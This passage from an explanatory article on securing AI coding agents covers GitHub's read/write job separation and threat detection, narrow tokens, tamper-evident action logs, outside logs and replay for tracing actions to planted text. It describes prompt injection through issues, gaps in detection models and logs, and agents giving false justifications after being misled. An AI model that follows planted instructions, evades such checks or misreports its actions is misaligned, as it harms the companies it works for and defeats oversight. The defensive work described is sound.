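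The sandbox can also leave a route to credentials that the coding agent can use but not read. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox has an optional filter on Linux that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. SSH agents receive requests through such a socket, so without the filter, a sandboxed command may be able to get a signature from the developer's SSH agent.

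### Separate jobs for reading and writing

A company that uses agents in repository jobs can divide the work so that the part that reads outsiders' text has no permission to write. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in which Levi found the GitLost leak, is built this way. In *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub says it assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

The agent runs in an isolated container with read-only access to the repository, and a firewall limits its connections. A separate proxy holds the key for the model service, and a gateway that the agent can't open holds the credentials for MCP servers, so the proxy and gateway both work as brokers.

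To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent submits a structured request, which the system stores. Nothing happens on GitHub until the agent has stopped. Other jobs then check the stored requests, and a job with write permission carries out those that pass. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, this separation lets the system validate each request and limit how many of each kind it accepts. For example, a workflow's author could allow three pull requests per run and no comments. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so no wording in an issue can change them. The software can also remove web addresses and recognisable secrets from the text of the requests.

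GitHub concludes that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository. The agent can still influence it indirectly, because it writes the proposal that another job carries out.

#### What the check can miss

GitHub runs a threat detection job between the agent's job and the write jobs. A model receives the agent's output, any code changes and a description of the workflow's purpose. It outputs a separate yes or no for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes. Any yes stops all of the writes, and so does a failure of the detection job. The workflow's author can add conventional scanners or turn detection off.

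By default, this model comes from the same AI engine as the agent, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, so the two may share weaknesses. If a false error message misleads the agent into thinking a project needs an extra package, it may also mislead the second model. The second model has an advantage because its task is to look for threats instead of fixing the bug. In the census of hidden text, GPT-5.6 Luna screened attacks as data and later followed some of the same attacks when it worked as an agent, so the task probably makes a difference. Authors who want more independence can choose a different engine for the check.

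The three questions also leave gaps. GitHub's description of a leaked secret covers API keys, tokens, passwords and other credentials. A private README file may contain none of these and still be confidential. GitLost needed only an overly broad read permission and one public comment, which the workflow allowed. Limiting the number of comments would not have helped, because the first one contained the private text.

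A code change can be unwanted without looking malicious. The line that adds a package to the booking software might pass every check if the package is real and the tests pass. GitHub warns of a milder version of this problem, in which an agent without secrets can still flood a project with pointless issues and pull requests. The safest last step for code changes is to have a person read the pull request before it is merged.

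### The cost of narrow permissions

An agent with narrow permissions will sometimes fail at a legitimate task. It may trace a bug to a shared library in another repository, or need to install a package from an address the firewall blocks. The developer then has to grant more access or do that part herself. If this happens often, she may give the agent a broad token to avoid the interruptions.

Fine-grained tokens have some drawbacks. GitHub says they can't do everything classic tokens can, although it is working to close the gaps. Each token covers only one owner, so a developer whose task involves two organisations needs two tokens. If an organisation's owners have to approve a token, she also has to wait for them.

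The best available measurement comes from Anthropic, which found that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. At that rate, a developer who would have seen 50 prompts in a day would see eight. The sandbox sets a fixed boundary, and the agent can run commands inside it without asking the developer to approve each one. With fewer prompts, the developer may also read the remaining ones more carefully, though Anthropic didn't measure that.

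The figure is limited evidence about narrow credentials because it covers files and network connections rather than repository permissions. It also comes from Anthropic, which makes the product and gives no details of how it counted. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks failed because the sandbox blocked something they needed. A fuller test would compare how many of the same real tasks agents finish with a broad token and with a narrow one, and how often they have to ask for help.

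Security checks can interrupt legitimate work too. GitHub's guide to threat detection lists false positives and timeouts on large code changes among the common problems. It suggests adjusting the model's instructions and, if every run fails, temporarily turning the check off to find the cause. Someone who forgets to turn it back on loses the protection without noticing anything wrong.

Even revoking tokens can disrupt work. After Fly.io reset its GitHub connections, automatic deployment stopped working for each affected repository until the person who had connected it signed in again. If that person was on holiday or had left the company, a colleague would presumably have had to set up a new connection. Short-lived tokens that software renews automatically avoid most of this work, which is one reason to prefer them to long-lived tokens that someone has to replace by hand.

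Narrow permissions cause the least trouble for agents with predictable jobs. An agent that sorts new issues needs to read them and add labels, but it doesn't need a shell, private repositories or permission to push. Its owner can discover a missing permission in a few test runs. This kind of agent is also the most exposed to strangers, so it benefits most from narrow permissions. A developer's agent on a laptop has less predictable work, and a reasonable starting point is a broker with access to one repository and one side branch. The developer can add access to a second repository when a task requires it and remove that access afterwards.

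## Action logs and tracing an action back to its source

A narrow token limits what a misdirected agent can do, but the company in the booking example would still want to know why its build file now downloads an extra package. To find out, it needs a log of what the agent read and did. A good log narrows the search to a few passages of text. The company can then rerun the task, leaving out one passage at a time, to see whether the agent still adds the package.

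### A record for one push

This invented record has the main facts an investigator would need about the push. The hashes are shortened.

```
{
  "session_id": "s-4821",
  "user": "developer@example.com",
  "agent": "coding-agent-17",
  "request": "Fix the failing tests in issue 52",
  "items_read": [
    {"source": "issue 52", "author": "outside account", "sha256": "7be1..."},
    {"source": "build file", "author": "project", "sha256": "c04a..."}
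  ],
  "tool_call": {"tool": "git_push", "repository": "booking",
                "branch": "fix-52", "commit": "a91f..."},
  "policy_decision": {"rule": "side-branch-push, version 3", "result": "allowed"},
  "credential_id": "sha256:5d20...",
  "approval": null,
  "result": {"accepted": true, "commit": "a91f...", "time": "2026-11-10T12:04:31Z"}
}
```

For each item the agent read, the log records the origin, the author and a hash of the raw text, including any comments that GitHub's web page doesn't display. If the author of a GitHub issue edits it later, the new text won't match the hash. The company also has to keep a copy of the original text, because it can't be recovered from the hash.

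The log needs to include the tool call's arguments. A record containing only the word "push" could describe either a harmless fix or the change to the build file. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out this gap in AIMS, an IETF working-group draft on agent identity. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

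The credential field contains a hash of the token, as in GitHub's audit log. The policy field includes a version number because the company may change the rule later. An approval field with the value "null" means that nobody approved the push, whereas a missing field would leave it unclear whether anyone had.

Companies don't yet have a common format for agent action logs. The IETF draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes one for signed records of an agent's messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events.

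### Joining the agent's log to the code host's

The agent's software records the request and the text the agent read, while the code host records the credential used and the push it accepted. A shared session identifier lets an investigator match the two sets of records.

GitHub does this for its Copilot agents through the session link in each commit message and the session field in the audit log described earlier. An investigator can search the audit log for that session to see what else the agent did. Anyone can type a similar link into a commit message, but GitHub signs the cloud agent's commits, and the signature covers the message.

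When an agent on a laptop pushes with the developer's token, GitHub has no session identifier to record. The company can instead use the commit's hash to match GitHub's log to the agent's, unless someone has rebased the commit, which gives it a new hash. A credential broker makes this easier because it records which session each push came from, so the company can use the broker's log to link the other two without relying on what the agent reports.

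Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent sends emails for a firm. For one email, the records of three separate systems match. The agent's log lists the recipient, the attachment and a permission grant. The authorisation server recorded a person approving that grant at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. For another email, the agent's log has no shared identifier and the authorisation server's log for that hour is lost. They conclude that an auditor can't determine whether anyone approved the second email. The missing log is a record-keeping failure, but it isn't evidence of a violation.

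### What Copilot and Claude Code keep

Both GitHub Copilot and Claude Code can produce much of this record, but the fullest versions are often optional or short-lived.

| Record | Contents | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit log | Action, session identifier, person who started it | 180 days in GitHub's view |
| Copilot session log | The agent's reasoning and the tools it used | GitHub calls the link from the commit permanent |
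| Copilot usage records | Prompts, responses and tool calls | 48 hours through GitHub's API, or as long as the company keeps a streamed copy |
| Claude Code transcript | Messages, tool calls and results | 30 days on the developer's machine by default |
| Claude Code telemetry | Prompts, model requests, errors and tool results | As long as the company keeps it |

In the booking example, the colleague asks about the package after two weeks. If the agent was Claude Code, the transcript is probably still on the developer's laptop. If the colleague had asked after five weeks, the software would already have deleted it unless she had changed the setting. Anthropic also keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days by default, though some enterprise customers can choose zero retention.

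The transcript is weak evidence by itself because the agent usually runs under the developer's account and may be able to edit it. A company can avoid this problem by exporting telemetry to its own server, but someone has to turn the export on. The exported events cover each prompt, model request, error and tool result.

Traces from Anthropic's Claude Code link each prompt to the tool calls that follow it, but by default they leave out the text of prompts and the content of tool calls. Even if an administrator turns these on, Claude Code cuts content off at 60 KB by default and doesn't record the output of a tool call that ends in an error.

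A repository's settings can also turn off part of the export, unless an administrator or the developer has set that option elsewhere. An attacker who added such a setting to a project might therefore reduce the evidence as well as misdirect the agent. Administrators can prevent this by setting the option in the company's managed settings.

Copilot's usage records are available only to certain enterprise customers, who have to enable them. GitHub trims records that exceed 1 MB and marks the trimmed ones, so an investigator can tell that something is missing.

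### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash<sub>*n*</sub> = SHA-256(hash<sub>*n*−1</sub>, *n*, entry<sub>*n*</sub>)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose output changes if the data changes even slightly. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system that runs outside the agent's machine and uses a chain of these hashes.

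Suppose someone deletes the mention of issue 52 from entry 40. The entry no longer matches its stored hash. If they also replace that hash, entry 41 no longer matches its own hash, which depends on entry 40's original hash. Hiding the change requires recalculating every later hash, which someone with full control of the log can do.

The company can guard against this by regularly copying the latest hash to a place that person can't change. A rewritten chain won't match the copy. The copy can also reveal that someone removed the last few entries, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes using a blockchain for these copies, because anyone relying on a log that the operator controls still has to trust the operator.

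A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false when it was written or one that the software never wrote. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Aider, an open-source coding agent. The experimenters made Aider's software omit a model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

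Some agents' logs are incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another open-source coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a reply contained several, the software rejected it, prompted the model for a single call and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs that used GPT-5.5, either for this reason or for one similar to it.

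### A second log outside the agent

Dai and colleagues' solution is a second log that the agent's software can't write to. Their log recorded all traffic between the software and the model, every process started, and every file changed. They compared it with the agent's record to find messages the agent's record had left out, which appeared only in the second log, and messages that had been invented or altered, which appeared only in the agent's record.

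They set the rules for this comparison before collecting the records for their strictest test, which covered 84 runs of three agents. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It also found SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of the unaltered records.

Reading the record alone was much less effective. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, recognised 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

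The outside log has to cover processes as well as messages. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failed test result into a pass before it reached either the model or the agent's record. The message log contained the same false result, but the process log showed that the test had failed, which exposed the change every time.

The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so longer sessions could bring other problems. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps an outside log like this, but the code host already provides one for pushes. The company can compare the pushes in the agent's log with those on GitHub. A push that appears only on GitHub may have come from a thief, the developer or an agent whose log has a gap.

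This comparison matters if the company claims that a person approves every push by its agent. Zhao and colleagues show that one push with no recorded approval disproves the claim, provided the approval log is complete. Proving the claim requires evidence that no push is missing from the records, which the agent's own log can't provide.

### Asking the agent for a reason

Even a complete log may contain dozens of passages that could have led to the push. An investigator could ask the agent why it added the package, or read the reasoning in its session log. Either can provide a lead. For example, if the agent writes that the issue recommended the package, the investigator can check the issue.

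But the model's answer doesn't prove what caused the action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model misled by planted text can give a false justification for what it did. The planted text might even supply that justification.

A second model that reads the log may not do much better. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best method identified the step that caused a failure in only about 14% of cases. Newer models may have improved on that, but Dai and colleagues found that 2026 models overestimated the share of their evidence that came from anything other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

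### Labels that follow the data

Another approach is to record the source of each piece of data while the agent works. CaMeL, a system Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. The other extracts values from outside text but can't call tools.

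Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source. A value calculated from two others gets the labels of both. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to summarize issue 52 and email the summary to a colleague. The colleague's address is labeled "developer" and the summary is labeled "issue 52". The policy allows outside text in the body of an email but requires the address to come from the developer. An instruction planted in the issue to send the summary elsewhere can't change the address or add another email, though it might still distort the summary.

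If the package name had been labeled "issue 52", a policy could also have blocked the change to the build file until the developer approved it. The labels would also give an investigator a provenance record, which shows where the data and instructions behind an action came from.

He and colleagues tested CaMeL against a fixed set of attacks, and none succeeded. But CaMeL completed about 20% fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent and used about five times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. These figures come from researchers with a competing system, but their explanation for the lost tasks is convincing. A program written before the agent has seen any outside text can't adapt to what the agent finds. This is a serious limitation for a coding agent, which often has to read an error message before deciding what to do next.

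#### Where the labels stop

An ordinary coding agent puts the request, the issue and the files into one context. When the model writes a package name, the software can check whether that name appeared in the issue. If it did, the model may have copied it from there or produced it from its training data.

Text can also influence an action without supplying any of its words. The issue might include only a remark that the tests passed before the company removed "the old date library", from which the model might infer which package to install. Or a comment might lead the agent to skip a check, leaving no copied value to trace.

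The software could label everything the model writes with the source of everything in its context. That would be safe, but once the agent had read issue 52, every later action would have that label, including actions the developer had asked for. CaMeL avoids this by keeping outside text away from the model that plans the work, but this also prevents it from completing some tasks.

### Replaying the task without the suspect text

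Replay tests a suspected cause by removing it, as Nakibly and Babo did with the hidden text in GitHub posts. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes the general method as deleting or replacing an event, running the agent again from that point and measuring the difference:

effect of event *e* = *U*(original run) − *U*(run without *e*)

Here *U* is a score for the outcome, such as 1 if the agent adds the package and 0 if it doesn't. An agent may make different choices when it repeats the same task, so Shah runs each version many times and compares how often each outcome occurs.

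Suppose the company suspects one sentence in issue 52. It rebuilds the context from the log, with the same model, request and files, but uses mock tools so that nothing reaches GitHub. It then runs the agent 20 times with the suspect sentence and 20 times without it, keeping the rest of the issue so that the agent still has something to fix. The agent pushes the extra package in 18 of the runs with the sentence and 1 of the runs without it.

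The agent added the package in 90% of runs with the sentence and 5% of runs without it. With only 20 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 70% to 97% with the sentence and 1% to 24% without it. The intervals are still far apart, so the sentence makes the agent more likely to add the package.

#### What the result implies about the original run

The original run happened once, and nobody can repeat it exactly. The company can still estimate how likely it is that the agent would have added the package anyway. The agent does so in 5% of runs without the sentence. At most, then, 5 of every 90 runs that add the package with the sentence would also have added it without one:

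0.05 / 0.90 ≈ 5.6%

If these rates are exact, there is at least a 94% chance that the agent would not have added the package in the original run without the sentence. If the true rates are at the least favourable ends of the confidence intervals, 24% and 70%, the chance that it would have added the package anyway could be as high as about a third.

The calculation assumes that the replay matches the original conditions, but the vendor may have changed or withdrawn the model since the original run. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers group requests for processing. The company should therefore check how often the replay reproduces the agent's earlier actions.

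It also assumes that the agent made the push. Even if the agent would readily add the package, someone who stole the token could have made the same change, so the company first has to find the push in the session log.

Finding the sentence that caused an action doesn't establish that anyone meant harm, because the sentence may be an honest description of a fix that worked for someone else.

#### Several causes at once

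Sometimes an action depends on two events together. An issue might name the package, while a test result leads the agent to treat it as urgent. If removing either event alone prevents the push, each one looks fully responsible.

Shah's software gives each step a share of the credit by averaging its effect across many combinations with the other steps, a measure known as the Shapley value. In an artificial case where two steps together caused a failure and a third did nothing, the first two received 0.44 and 0.45, and the third about 0. The total was 0.909, close to the correct value of 0.91.

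Another problem is that if the company restarts a run from an early step, the agent also remakes all its later decisions, so an unimportant early step can seem to matter. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers, and the software doesn't handle real tools that change things outside the test.

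### Replay as a defence

AttriGuard checks a tool call before it runs by repeating the agent's decision with the outside text rewritten to keep its information but weaken anything that works as an instruction. If the agent no longer proposes the same call, AttriGuard concludes that the original call probably resulted from prompt injection. It keeps the earlier steps the same in both versions, so any difference is more likely to come from the rewritten text.

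He and colleagues tested the defence with four models and two sets of tasks. None of the attacks with fixed text succeeded. With the defence, the agent completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks and used about twice as many tokens. When attackers knew how the defence worked and could keep revising their text, 6.6% of attacks succeeded against an agent using Gemini 2.5.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares what the agent does with the original outside text and with suspicious passages removed. It also replaces the user's request with a fixed question to test whether the outside text can direct the agent without that request. If an action seems to depend on the suspicious passages, AgentSentry removes them and lets the agent continue. No attack succeeded in the main tests, and the system interfered with 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless tasks, depending on the model.

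Zhang and colleagues also tested AttriGuard with GPT-4o. On average, 4.15% of attacks succeeded, and AttriGuard interfered with 25.77% of harmless tasks. These results are worse than those its developers reported, possibly because the two teams used different models and attacks. Each team's system performed best in that team's tests, so an independent comparison would be more reliable.

Neither result transfers directly to coding. Both teams used AgentDojo, whose tasks involve travel, office work, banking and messages. In those tasks, the user's request usually makes clear which actions it calls for. He et al. exclude requests that hand control to outside text, such as asking an agent to complete a to-do list that a stranger can edit. Asking an agent to fix whatever an issue describes comes close to that, because the developer wants the agent to follow part of the issue.

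### Approval as evidence

A record that the developer approved the push could settle some of these questions, depending on what she saw and who made the record. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation of an email under the user's name, but the authorisation server had no matching grant. The chat window was part of the agent's own software, so its record was not independent evidence that the user had confirmed the email. AIMS states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

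For a push, a stronger approval record would contain the changes as the developer saw them and the hash of the commit she approved. If the agent changed the build file after she approved it, the pushed commit would have a different hash. A system outside the agent's control should write the record, and the approval should require something the agent can't supply, such as a touch on a security key.

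The record also has to show whether an action came from a fresh decision or an old permission. Choosing "don't ask again" in March is poor evidence that a developer wanted a particular push in November. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes logs for Cowork, another of the company's agent products, that show whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or it ran automatically under existing permissions.

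People stop reading approval requests when they are frequent, which makes each approval less informative. Zhao and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, but give no measurements. A company could collect its own from Claude Code's traces, which record how long each tool call waited for a permission decision. Approval of a 400-line change within one second suggests that nobody read it. A long wait doesn't prove that the developer read the change, since she may have been away from her desk.

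Zhao and colleagues suggest that people approve a defined batch of actions instead of each one separately. For a coding agent, the developer could review one finished pull request instead of 50 commands. She would see the line that adds the package next to the rest of the fix, and the record would show which changes she accepted.

### Secrets and privacy in full logs

The logs most useful for explaining an agent's actions also collect the most sensitive material. Claude Code's session transcripts can include any password the agent reads, and Anthropic says only the operating system's file permissions protect those files. A company that exports the same content to a central server puts many developers' secrets in one place.

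Full logs also record what developers asked the agent, when they worked and how quickly they approved each request. A manager could use these logs, which are meant for investigating attacks, to monitor staff. Companies therefore need rules about who may open the logs and for what purpose.

Removing sensitive text reduces these risks but can destroy evidence. Without the exact wording of issue 52, the company can't replay the task. One compromise is to keep the full text for a short time and the hashes, identifiers and decisions for longer. If someone reports a suspicious push, the company can keep that session's text until the investigation ends.

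The system in *aiAuthZ* supports this kind of deletion without breaking its hash chain. The chain covers a hash of the sensitive content instead of the encrypted content, so after the software erases the content, the chain still passes verification and the log still shows what the system decided.

A digest can leak information too. If the erased text was a short password, someone with the digest could hash millions of likely passwords until one matched. Removing secrets before calculating the digest avoids this, but scanners miss many of them, as Apiiro's files showed. The company should therefore replace any credential it finds in a log, even if it has already deleted the text.
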